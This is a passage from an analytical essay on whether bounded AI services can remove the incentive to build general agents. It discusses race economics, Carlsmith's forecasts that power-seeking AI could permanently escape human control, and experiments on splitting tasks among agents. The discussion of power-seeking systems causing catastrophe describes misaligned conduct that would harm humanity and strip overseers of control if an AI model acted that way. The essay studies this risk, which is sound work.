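To put safety back into the comparison, Sytsma calculated how much Tool World's other advantages, such as lower risk, would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth until 2045. The result was 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's GDP (the total value of what an economy produces), with the lowest figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly small amount, because preventing human extinction would plausibly be worth far more. A society could therefore reasonably turn down general agents even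 on assumptions that favour them.

A builder counts only its own share of the gains and harms. If an agent adds 1,000 to the economy and competition leaves its builder with 2% of that, the builder gains 20. But the effect on GDP can also understate the incentive to build an agent. An agent that wins money from other traders may make its owner rich while adding nothing to GDP, and an agent that helps one country dominate another may be worth a lot to that country while reducing total output.

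Timing affects the builder's gain as well. Sytsma estimates that enabling agents to replicate themselves one year earlier would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, with a plausible range of 20% to 380%. A company that could keep even a small part of that would have good reason to hurry. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how a temporary lead in AGI could turn into economic dominance.

### When profitable services pay for the race

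Competition can give a company a reason to build an agent even if the agent is no more useful than before. The builder with excellent services had no reason to build one, because its services were worth 110. If it expects a rival's agent to take some of its customers, those services might be worth only 80. As long as G is still 120, the agent's incremental value rises from 10 to 40 and the builder goes ahead. Two companies could therefore both build agents because neither is sure the other won't, even if each would otherwise be content with services.

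Economists study races like this as all-pay contests, in which every competitor pays for its effort whether it wins or loses. In a simple version with two teams trying to invent AGI, each team's chance of success is

a × x / (b + x + y)

where x is the team's own effort and y is its rival's. The best chance that the team's technology allows is a, while b represents the difficulty of the research. Each unit of effort costs c, and AGI is worth 1 to the winner.

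A team that cares only about winning, but can't afford to lose money on average, will keep adding effort until its expected winnings only just cover its costs. This happens when the two teams' combined effort reaches

a/c − b

The stronger team has a higher limit, so it can continue after the weaker team would start to lose money, and the weaker team stays out. If a is 0.4, b is 2 and c is 0.1, the stronger team's limit is 2, and it has a 20% chance of inventing AGI.

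Now suppose that the same research can also lead to an intermediate prize, such as a profitable narrow AI system. It is worth 0.4, and the technology allows at best a 0.5 chance of getting it without AGI. Multiplying the two gives 0.2, which the team can add to the 0.4 it already had when it works out how much effort it can afford:

(0.4 + 0.2) / 0.1 − 2 = 4

The team's effort doubles, and its chance of inventing AGI rises from 20% to about 27%. AGI is no more valuable than before, but the narrow product now pays for some of the research.

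This is awkward for Drexler, because profitable services can speed up the race they are supposed to make unnecessary. The effect occurs only if the narrow product is a by-product of AGI research. If a company could earn the same money without that research, the services would be an alternative to the race, and their value would count as S. AI companies are probably somewhere in between. A foundation model can support a translation service, a coding assistant or a general agent, so selling the first two helps pay for work that also leads towards the third.

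An intermediate prize also makes the race harder to stop. In this example, a 50% tax on the winnings from AGI would reduce the team's effort to zero if there were no intermediate prize. With the prize, the same tax only lowers effort from 4 back to 2, and the government would have to take all of the winnings to end the race. Automated research would have a similar effect. If it halved the cost of effort, the team's limit would rise from 2 to 6 even without the intermediate prize.

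The result also depends on what the teams want. If the stronger team tries to maximise its profit instead of its chance of winning, it puts in only about 0.83 units of effort when it has no competition. A weaker rival that wants to win above all, with a limit of 1.5, would then enter and provide about 70% of the combined effort. So even if the leading company aimed for a comfortable profit because of services, its lower effort could draw in a team that cared more about AGI than about money.

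The contest is very simple, with a single round and a prize whose value everyone knows, so it can't be used to predict how much any company will spend. But it shows why a large market for services isn't, by itself, evidence that the incentive to build a general agent is weak.

### Forecasts of a strong incentive

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith considered highly capable planners that understand what they could do with more power. He thought it 80% likely that there would be strong incentives to build them if people could do so at an affordable cost by 2070.

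Carlsmith's main reason was how useful such planners would be, but he also gave some weight to the cost of the alternatives. Automating tasks one at a time is difficult when there is little data about each one. It might be cheaper to train one planner with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith counted this as an incentive even if customers didn't care how the system worked. He compared it to the incentive to make flammable tables when people want tables and the cheapest wood is flammable.

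The tables show how C could be negative after all. Suppose an agent and a collection of services would each be worth 110, but the agent costs 20 less to develop. With L at 10, the builder chooses the agent, although its incremental value is zero. Drexler's claim that a general agent would offer no extra value doesn't rule this out unless services are also about as cheap to develop.

Carlsmith attributed the remaining 20% mainly to the possibility that planning and a broad understanding of the world are less useful than they seem. Collections of specialised systems might do most tasks without together forming such a planner, which is close to Drexler's picture. Carlsmith added that developers might avoid planners because of the danger, or because planners might deserve moral concern.

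Several groups have since given their own figures for the same statement. They include superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events:

| Forecasters | Chance of a strong incentive | Chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 80% | About 5% |
| 11 reviewers of Carlsmith's report (median) | 80% | 2% |
| 21 superforecasters working separately, 2022 (median) | 85% | 0.3% |
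| Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 (median) | 90% | 1% |

The chance of a strong incentive is conditional on such systems being feasible. The last column gives the overall chance that AI systems seeking power permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Carlsmith raised his own overall figure to more than 10% in 2022 but didn't publish new figures for the separate steps.

Individual estimates of the incentive varied widely around the medians, from 20% to 90% among reviewers and from 20% to 100% among superforecasters. Still, most of the forecasters expected a strong incentive, including many who thought catastrophe very unlikely. After discussion, the superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith about the incentive, but they put the chance that very damaging failures would grow into a permanent loss of human control at only 5%, compared with his 40%. Shah had called the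 incentive to build AGI the crux for many people, but it doesn't seem to have been the crux for these forecasters, who disagreed much more about what would happen after someone built the systems.

These figures are weaker evidence against Drexler than they appear. Carlsmith's definition of a planner doesn't require open-ended goals, and it includes systems that plan only when someone gives them a task. A strategic planning service like the one Drexler wanted to offer military leaders could meet the definition if it also carried out the plans they chose. Someone could therefore agree with the 90% figure and still think nobody has much reason to build a system with open-ended goals. Ben Garfinkel's unpublished notes supplied many of Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the incentive. As a reviewer, Garfinkel gave the incentive a probability of 80%, but wanted more clarity about the difference that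 separate parts might make.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure among the reviewers, 20%, and also wanted a clearer account of planning. Thorstad (2026) challenges a different step in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that nobody has established a strong enough version of the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. If he is right, general agents are less dangerous than Carlsmith feared, but the incentive to build them may be stronger, because builders who accept the argument will expect less harm to themselves.

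### How to find out

The simplest test for an economy would be to add a third scenario to Sytsma's model, in which AI researchers multiply as they do in Agent World but people choose the projects and check some of the results. If average growth stayed near 5.8%, a general agent would add little to what services could provide. If it fell towards 2.0%, keeping people in charge would be very expensive. The result would depend heavily on how much checking people had to do, which researchers could measure in laboratories that already use AI.

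A single builder would learn more from a direct trial. Two similar businesses could use the same model with the same budget. In one, people would choose tasks from a list that the AI had drawn up. In the other, the AI would have a standing instruction to increase profits and would choose its own tasks. The builder should compare profits after deducting the cost of people's time and any losses, fines and compensation. The general agent would be worth little more if the profits were about the same, or if the gap closed as services improved. It would be worth much more if the gap widened with each new model.

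Such a trial would have to run for a long time or include many businesses, because an agent that earns slightly more each month but occasionally bankrupts its owner would do well in a short, small trial. Insurance prices could help reveal this risk. If an insurer who had to cover all the damage charged more than the agent added in profit, the agent would be worth having only if someone else bore the risk.

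Forecasters could also answer a narrower question than Carlsmith's: if excellent services were already available, how much more would various builders pay for a system that chose its own goals? The highest estimates would matter more than the average, because one keen builder could be enough for such a system to be built. A trial among ordinary businesses would probably miss that builder.

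## Whether hard tasks can be split into bounded pieces

A general agent would be worth most to its builder if it could do valuable work that no collection of services could do. Some hard tasks might require such an agent, unless the factored cognition hypothesis is right and these tasks can be split among separate workers who each do a small part without seeing the rest. Shah's hope that services would leave little incentive to build a general agent relied on that hypothesis.

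In the comments under *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah compared Drexler's model with iterated amplification, a proposal for building a very capable AI system out of weaker ones. The system splits a question into smaller and smaller subquestions until a basic model can answer each one, then combines the answers. If every hard question can be split this way, services can take on harder work by adding more subquestions, and no part has to consider the whole problem. But answering any question that can't be split would require a system that can consider the whole problem at once.

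### Why Drexler expects work to divide

Drexler's main evidence that hard tasks can be split is that people already split them. A chemical company needs organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, and different people learn and do each of them. People have to specialize because they learn slowly, but Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the division would make sense even without human limits, because a chemist's daily work depends very little on what the accountants know. Somebody must coordinate the departments, but that job requires only a small part of each one's knowledge.

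Drexler's most detailed example is engineering design. One service turns a client's words, sketches and gestures into a rough description of the product. Another turns that description into formal specifications, checking with the client when something is unclear. A third repeatedly proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications, storing the useful ones in a library for later projects. Human engineers organise design in much the same way. He thinks that putting the work inside one opaque system would hide this structure without removing it.

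Dividing a task can also improve the result. A system trained only on driving would have few examples of children running after balls, because this is rare on roads. A separate model of human behaviour could learn from settings where it is common, such as playgrounds, and provide what it learned to the driving system.

Drexler also cites a translation system that Google researchers built from thousands of small networks and a managing component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the networks specialised in different and rather peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning. As Drexler argues, this suggests that even a task that seems indivisible can be divided. But the training process found the division, and no engineer would have specified it. The example therefore supports the idea that work has parts more strongly than the idea that people can understand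 and test each part.

### An essay that wouldn't come apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo used writing that essay as a counterexample to the idea that hard tasks can be split into bounded pieces. Most of the time, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding a high-level idea, or how one service that did all the understanding would work with another that did the writing. The first would have to pass on whatever the second might need, which wouldn't be clear until the writing was under way.

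Ngo accepted that an intelligent system might have parts, as long as people didn't have to understand each one. But then, he pointed out, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be as dangerous as any other agent. He thought the same objection probably applied to iterated amplification, though less strongly, because people need to understand only its smallest questions, not its middle layers.

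Some of the work on the essay was split into bounded tasks. Drexler commented on early drafts, and Ngo corrected the summary of his views. But Drexler could review the drafts well because he had a complete picture of his own ideas, so his review added a second person who understood the whole. It doesn't show that a reader who saw only one paragraph could have caught the same mistakes.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could do hard tasks by splitting them into bounded pieces, before language models were good enough to take their place. In one experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns at a mathematical puzzle, each starting from the code and notes left by the others, and groups solved some of the puzzles. In another, which Ought described in 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only one step of an argument and never the review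 itself. Together they could identify some of the false claims, because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. But they often disagreed about which steps were valid, even though the arguments were only a few steps long. The experiments were small, and people are a poor substitute for software that can try the same step a hundred times.

### The arithmetic of long chains

Even a task that divides perfectly may fail because it has so many pieces. If each step succeeds with probability p and every step has to be right, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, a chain of 1,000 steps works about 37% of the time:

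0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Short steps make it cheap to try each one several times. If three agents attempt every step and the majority wins, a step succeeds when at least two of them are right:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.999997

0.999997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.997

Having three agents vote on each step triples the work but raises the chance of completing the whole chain correctly from 37% to 99.7%. If three agents each attempted the whole chain without dividing it, at least two would get it right only 31% of the time, compared with 37% for a single agent.

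The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If one error in ten instead came from a step that the model gets wrong on every try, voting couldn't fix those steps, and the chance of finishing would fall to about 90%. Over a million steps it would be practically zero, however many votes each step received. The calculation also assumes that somebody knows the steps in advance and that each has a definite answer, so that the agents can tell when they agree, but neither is true of Ngo's essay.

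### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Leading language models in 2025 could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

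Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave every move to a separate agent. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned its own move and the new position. The system sampled answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because a model that rambles is usually confused. If an agent is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to one rival answer, the chance of completing n moves without an error is:

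1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)ⁿ

If each vote has a 99.9% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle, while a simple majority of three gives about 4%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a lead of three, and it made every move correctly.

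This required dividing the task into extremely small pieces, because the agents' votes counted together only if their answers were identical, and long answers rarely match exactly. According to the paper's formulas, the job would cost more than 10,000 times as much if each agent were given 10,000 moves at the same error rate.

Errors were nearly independent. In a test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never failed on the same one. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers helped mainly by making two agents less likely to fail on the same move.

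The result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure reliably without any agent seeing more than a small part of it. But the agents were given the strategy in their instructions, and Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. They distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which follows one, and say that they tested execution. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide, or for which finding the division would take too much computing.

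In a preliminary test, the researchers also had agents do the dividing. Some agents proposed ways to split the multiplication of large numbers into two simpler tasks, others voted on the proposals, and others solved the smallest pieces. The researchers found the results promising, but multiplication also has a procedure people have known for centuries.

Research is harder to split because nobody can write down the steps beforehand, but some kinds should divide more easily than others. In mathematics, a lemma, or intermediate result, states exactly what it assumes and establishes, so people can use it without knowing its proof. Research that relies on an overall impression of someone's ideas should be harder to divide, because an impression doesn't come with precise assumptions and conclusions.

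### One agent against several on the same budget

Teams of agents often look better than they are because they use more computing. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this advantage in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by comparing single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In one kind of team a coordinator directed the other members, in another the members talked among themselves, and a third combined the two. In the simplest kind, the members worked alone and their answers were only collected at the end. The study covered 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

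| Kind of task | Single agent's success rate | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Jobs at a computer's command line | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average change across all the tasks was −0.3%, but results differed enormously between tasks. In the finance tasks, one agent could study the news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator could then combine their findings. The Minecraft tasks consisted of steps done in sequence. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory,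 although looking up the recipe was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between agents used up budget that the team needed for thinking.

The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so the small differences in their results mean little. The differences in the finance and Minecraft results are too large to dismiss for that reason.

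Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the case for using a team on these tasks has probably weakened. But people also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again succeed less than 45% of the time.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything that a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that members of a team pass on after reading C. Then:

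I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the material they came from, because anyone who has the material could write the same messages and answer from those. This puts Ngo's complaint in mathematical form, since a summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any.

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several connected facts, limiting the number of tokens (pieces of text) each system could use for thinking. With 100 tokens, a design in which agents debated reached 37.0% accuracy and single agents 29.0%, but the models could hardly reason at all on so small a budget. At every larger budget, a single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best, so teams brought no benefit on these questions that justified the effort of organising them. With 500 tokens,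 for example, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best team design 38.0%.

The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of all the information it is given, but language models lose track of details in long texts. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-organised team can then do as well as a single agent. The proof also covers only information that has already been gathered. The finance agents were gathering new material, and one agent with a limited budget might not have found everything that three found together.

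### When a handover is worth its cost

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) explains much of the disagreement by noting that each side holds fixed something the other varies. A single agent gets worse as its task grows longer, and a team loses something at every handover. The paper measured both effects on a ledger-reconciliation task, then used the measurements to calculate the task length beyond which a chain of agents, each doing five steps, should outperform a single agent.

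An example shows why the length matters so much. Suppose a single agent's chance of error is 0.01% on its first step, 0.02% on its second, and so on. In a chain of agents, a new agent takes over every five steps and the chance of error returns to 0.01%, but each handover has a 1% chance of losing something essential.

| Length of task | One agent succeeds | Chain of agents succeeds |
|---|---|---|
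| 20 steps | 98% | 95% |
| 100 steps | 60% | 79% |

The two are level at about 45 steps. A model that handles long texts better would raise that number, and better handover notes would lower it. Both are improving, so a comparison made with one year's models may not hold for the next year's.

In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh and Salakhutdinov (2026) had a manager divide long computer jobs into subtasks and record which depended on which, so that agents could do independent subtasks at the same time. The system outperformed strong single agents by 3.4% to 25.5% and was about 1.5 times faster on one set of long web tasks.

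Fixed roles seem to cause more trouble. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) found that existing teams drifted off task two to five times as often as a single agent. It attributes this to designs that assign roles before anyone understands the task, and to agents that don't track the team's overall progress. Team size also matters. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams building web applications were most efficient with about eight agents, measured by tokens used per agent, and larger teams needed more and more coordination.

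Drexler's expectation therefore holds for work that can be split into parallel streams and for long procedures with known steps. It holds poorly for short tasks in which each decision depends on the previous one. None of these experiments included a task much like Ngo's essay.

### Nobody's job to check

A team can also complete every piece of a task and still fail at the task as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine agents. The team's manager divided a programming job into eight modules and gave each to a different coder. All nine agents ran on the same model.

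One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

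The single agents put more weight on catching sepsis than the teams did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models didn't always have larger gaps. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

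Judging from the records of the sepsis runs, this may be because teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Differences in these three habits statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for much less of it in the news task, so the explanation may not generalize. The study also covered only Claude models.

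This is awkward for Drexler, because the coders behaved much as good services should. They kept to their assigned modules, and he counts such focus as a safety advantage. But checking whether the whole program was safe wasn't part of any module. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the finished program's safety, with authority to change any module.

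Drexler could adopt that remedy, since checking a finished program is a bounded task. But it adds a member who looks at the whole program, so the work is less fully divided than it was supposed to be under factored cognition. A buyer of services would have to pay for that member too.

### Services, or copies of one model?

The agents in these experiments mostly fit Shah's definition of a service, because each had a limited job and limited resources. But the Hanoi agents were all copies of one general model, as were the members of each Claude team, and they differed only in their instructions. The experiments are therefore a reasonable test of the open agencies that Drexler proposed in 2023, in which one large model can fill several roles, but a poor test of his 2019 picture of many separately developed systems.

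*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that teams are easiest to justify when their members have real differences, such as different models, permissions, or independently verifiable expertise. Meyerson and colleagues expect broader tasks to need different models for different roles, partly because different models are less likely to make the same mistake. A team of true specialists could therefore do better than these teams of copies, though it could do worse if specialists are harder to coordinate.

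The single agents were also services, since each received a task and a budget, did the work and stopped. When one of them beat a team at planning in Minecraft, one bounded system outperformed several, which is no reason to give it open-ended goals. Shah counted even a system that makes strategic plans as a service, provided that its resources and time were limited. One large service can therefore do a task that can't be split, as long as the task eventually ends and the service can process all the information it needs at once. This would remove some of the opportunities that Drexler's model provides to inspect the work, which matters for safety, but the buyer would still not need a general agent.

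The incentive is harder to remove for work that can't be divided and has no endpoint. Someone who runs a company for ten years builds up the kind of impression that Ngo described, and a successor receives only some of it. A series of bounded services would face such a handover at the end of each run. If notes can't convey enough of that understanding, an owner has a reason to want one system that runs indefinitely. The owner could still set that system's goals, but it would no longer have the time limit that makes it a service.

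### A test on work like Ngo's essay

A decisive experiment would use work whose steps nobody has written down. Researchers could give AI systems everything that a living thinker has published, along with recordings of several conversations, and ask for a critical essay. They would compare three arrangements that use the same model and the same total budget, including whatever it costs to work out how to divide the job:

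- One agent keeps all the material in view.
- Many agents each see a small part, and people can understand what every agent is for.
- Many agents each see a small part, but an AI system designs the division and people need not understand it.

Judges would score each essay without knowing which arrangement had produced it, and the thinker would mark every place where it misrepresented their views. The researchers would repeat the test with increasing amounts of material, from a single article to a life's work, and again with separately trained specialists instead of copies.

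If Drexler is right, the second arrangement should keep up with the first as the material grows, whereas Ngo would expect it to fall steadily behind. If the third kept up and the second didn't, hard tasks could be split, but only in ways that people couldn't inspect. Services would then remain competitive but lose much of their safety appeal.

A longer trial could test handovers by running two similar research programmes for a year, with people setting the goals in both. In one, a single system would keep its memory throughout. In the other, a new system would take over every week with only its predecessor's notes. A small difference at the end would mean that bounded services could do even work that has no end point. If the continuous system did much better, and its lead grew each month, owners would have a practical reason to remove the time limit.

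## Whether one general model beats many specialised ones

A service can run on a model that does only one job or on a general model that can do thousands. Drexler expected specialised models to do most of the work, for much the same reasons that people specialise. In his online summary of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Rohin Shah compared this to vehicle design. Engineers optimise a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, and nobody tries to do both jobs with one vehicle.

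Systems built from separate parts usually come first because they need less computing power, but Shah expected end-to-end training to overtake them at each task once developers had enough data, computing power and model capacity. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be happening in robotics.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo objected that separate services would duplicate the mental faculties they had in common. Merging them would be cheaper, and it would be better still if the merged system could pick up a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thought the result would be the kind of AGI people worry about, and no longer a service.

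End-to-end training doesn't by itself make a system general. A speech recogniser can learn its whole job from recordings, with no hand-designed parts, and still only transcribe speech. Shah's examples are good evidence that learned structure works better than structure people design, but weaker evidence that one model should do everything, because that depends more on how much different tasks have in common.

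### What integration saves

Drexler replied to Shah by email that he thought people expected a general agent to be more flexible and efficient because of "an illusion of simplicity", which comes from hiding the agent's mechanism in an opaque box. An agent that can design bridges and treat patients still needs the mechanisms for both, plus something that chooses between them, even if they are all in one system.

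Two jobs may be able to share a mechanism. Drexler's own report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a single system that Google trained to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters, no more than a model for one pair, while 12 separate models would have had about 3.3 billion in total. Its translations were nearly as good as those of the best single-pair models, and later multilingual systems did better than the earlier specialised ones. The system represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways whatever their language, which suggests that it had learned much of the work once and reused it.

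The example supports Ngo, because the 12 tasks overlapped and merging them saved a great deal.

Drexler doubted that combining very different tasks in one model would bring the same saving. At the time, researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games, and he thought it would be surprising if one network design were best for playing Go, recognising faces and translating English into French. A commenter under Shah's summary suggested testing this by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays Mario to those of one that translates Greek, and seeing whether the networks learn to use the connections.

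Language models have since shown that many tasks overlap, at least among those people can put into words. When Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, he accepted that one system could have very broad abilities and that this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument about hidden complexity.

### Paying for general ability once

Also in 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett revised the services model to account for foundation models. He had understood Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, and that automation would spread gradually through the economy. Barnett acknowledged that Drexler might not have meant this. The report came out a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, too early to discuss foundation models.

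Training from scratch is reasonable when models are cheap, but very wasteful when each one needs an enormous amount of computing. Barnett asked readers to suppose that automating any single task costs $1 trillion. Alternatively, a developer could spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task. In billions of dollars, the cost of automating N tasks is:

separate models = 1,000 × N

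one general model, then adapted = 999 + N

| Tasks automated | Separate models | General model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

At 100 tasks, separate models cost about 91 times as much as one general model. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that making several products together costs less than making them separately.

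The saving is so large because Barnett assumed that one narrow system costs as much as general intelligence. If a narrow system cost only $5 billion, 100 of them would cost $500 billion, and the general model would be cheaper only above about 250 tasks. An economy has far more tasks than that, so the conclusion would probably still hold. But a hospital that only wants a system to read X-rays would have no reason to pay for a general model unless somebody else had already built one.

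In Barnett's version, automation could also arrive quickly instead of spreading over decades, because the first $999 billion automates nothing and each extra billion after that automates another task. He didn't expect it to arrive all at once, because general ability had grown gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He guessed that models able to automate almost everything would take between 10⁵ and 10¹⁰ times as much computing to train as models able to automate a few valuable tasks.

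### Why specialised models come back

Barnett still expected specialisation, because general models cost more to run. Developers would adapt a model to a task, then compress it as far as they could without making its results worse. A translation model could shrink a great deal, but one that did a chief executive's job might need as much breadth as possible.

Suppose that a general model costs 10 cents per job, while a compressed one costs 1 cent per job but takes $1 million to make and test. The compressed model pays for itself after about 11 million jobs:

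$1,000,000 / ($0.10 − $0.01) ≈ 11 million

A bank may well have 11 million payments to check, but some work, such as writing company strategies, is never needed that often. Specialised models therefore tend to take over frequent, predictable work and leave rare or unfamiliar work to general models. If the running costs of both models fell by 90%, the compressed model would need about 111 million jobs to pay for itself. Cheaper computing can therefore weaken the case for specialising, unless specialised models also become cheaper to make.

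This division of labour leaves general models with the work where an agent would be most useful. A manager can write instructions in advance for checking payments, but not for solving problems that nobody has foreseen.

Barnett also expected only a few firms to supply the base models, because training them costs so much. He thought a firm with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would have practically no customers. Most services would then be built on the same few models and could inherit the same faults, although a few suppliers might also be easier to control. Jared James Grogan argued in March 2026 that openly available models had already caught up with the best, so an expensive training run no longer gave a lasting advantage. The best open models are still some months behind. Even if Grogan is right about the trend, developers of services would still start from a general model,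 but they would have more to choose from.

### Two years at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind (2024) tried two specialised systems on that year's problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled only geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. But people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

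A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general language model that spends extra time reasoning. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, so experts no longer had to translate anything.

This is roughly what Shah had predicted. The structured systems came first, and a more integrated one replaced them within a year. But the problems were different, and AI in general had improved in the meantime. Google DeepMind had also slightly specialised this version of Gemini, a general model, by giving it extra training on mathematical solutions and some hints about Olympiad problems.

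The specialised systems also kept some advantages. AlphaGeometry 2 solved its problem at the 2024 Olympiad within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's AI Scores Silver at International Math Olympiad*. It could solve 84% of the competition's geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 54% for its predecessor. A computer can also check a formal proof, whereas human graders had to read Gemini's.

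### Doctors compare both kinds

Medicine provides closer comparisons, because doctors already use both general models and specialised products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate. These products answer clinical questions, and companies often present them as safer or more reliable than general models. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, found the reverse. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives the scores:

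| Test | Best general model | OpenEvidence | UpToDate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions | 97.4% (Gemini) | 89.6% | 88.4% |
| Realistic health conversations | 88.0% (GPT) | 62.6% | 61.3% |

The general models also outperformed the clinical tools on a third test, which used real questions from physicians. The published version of the study, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), adds that the clinical tools did only about as well on those questions as the AI summaries in Google Search.

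A few months later, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, reported the opposite. They took 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence and had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers without knowing which system had written them. Each physician saw questions from their own specialty. The score for each system was the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost:

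| System | Accuracy | Usefulness for care |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

OpenEvidence did best on source quality, with a score of +38.8. Answer length may explain some of GPT-5.5's poor result, since its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length doesn't explain why OpenEvidence beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

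This result warrants caution. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the survey, although independent researchers analysed the data. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it wrote to completed the evaluation, and about half of those who did had OpenEvidence accounts. The physicians without accounts also preferred its answers, but by a smaller margin.

A reviewer of the first version of the study by Vishwanath and colleagues thought that its design had "fundamental flaws", according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. The reviewer allowed, though, that the basic observation about general models might be right.

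Both studies used questions from HealthBench, a public collection of health conversations. The general models were far ahead in the first study, but OpenEvidence led by 14.1 points on accuracy in the second. Both the models and the scoring had changed between the studies. HealthBench's standard method checks each answer against a list of points it should contain, whereas Feng and colleagues asked specialists which of two answers they preferred. General models may be better at covering everything on a list, while specialised products may be better at writing answers that doctors prefer.

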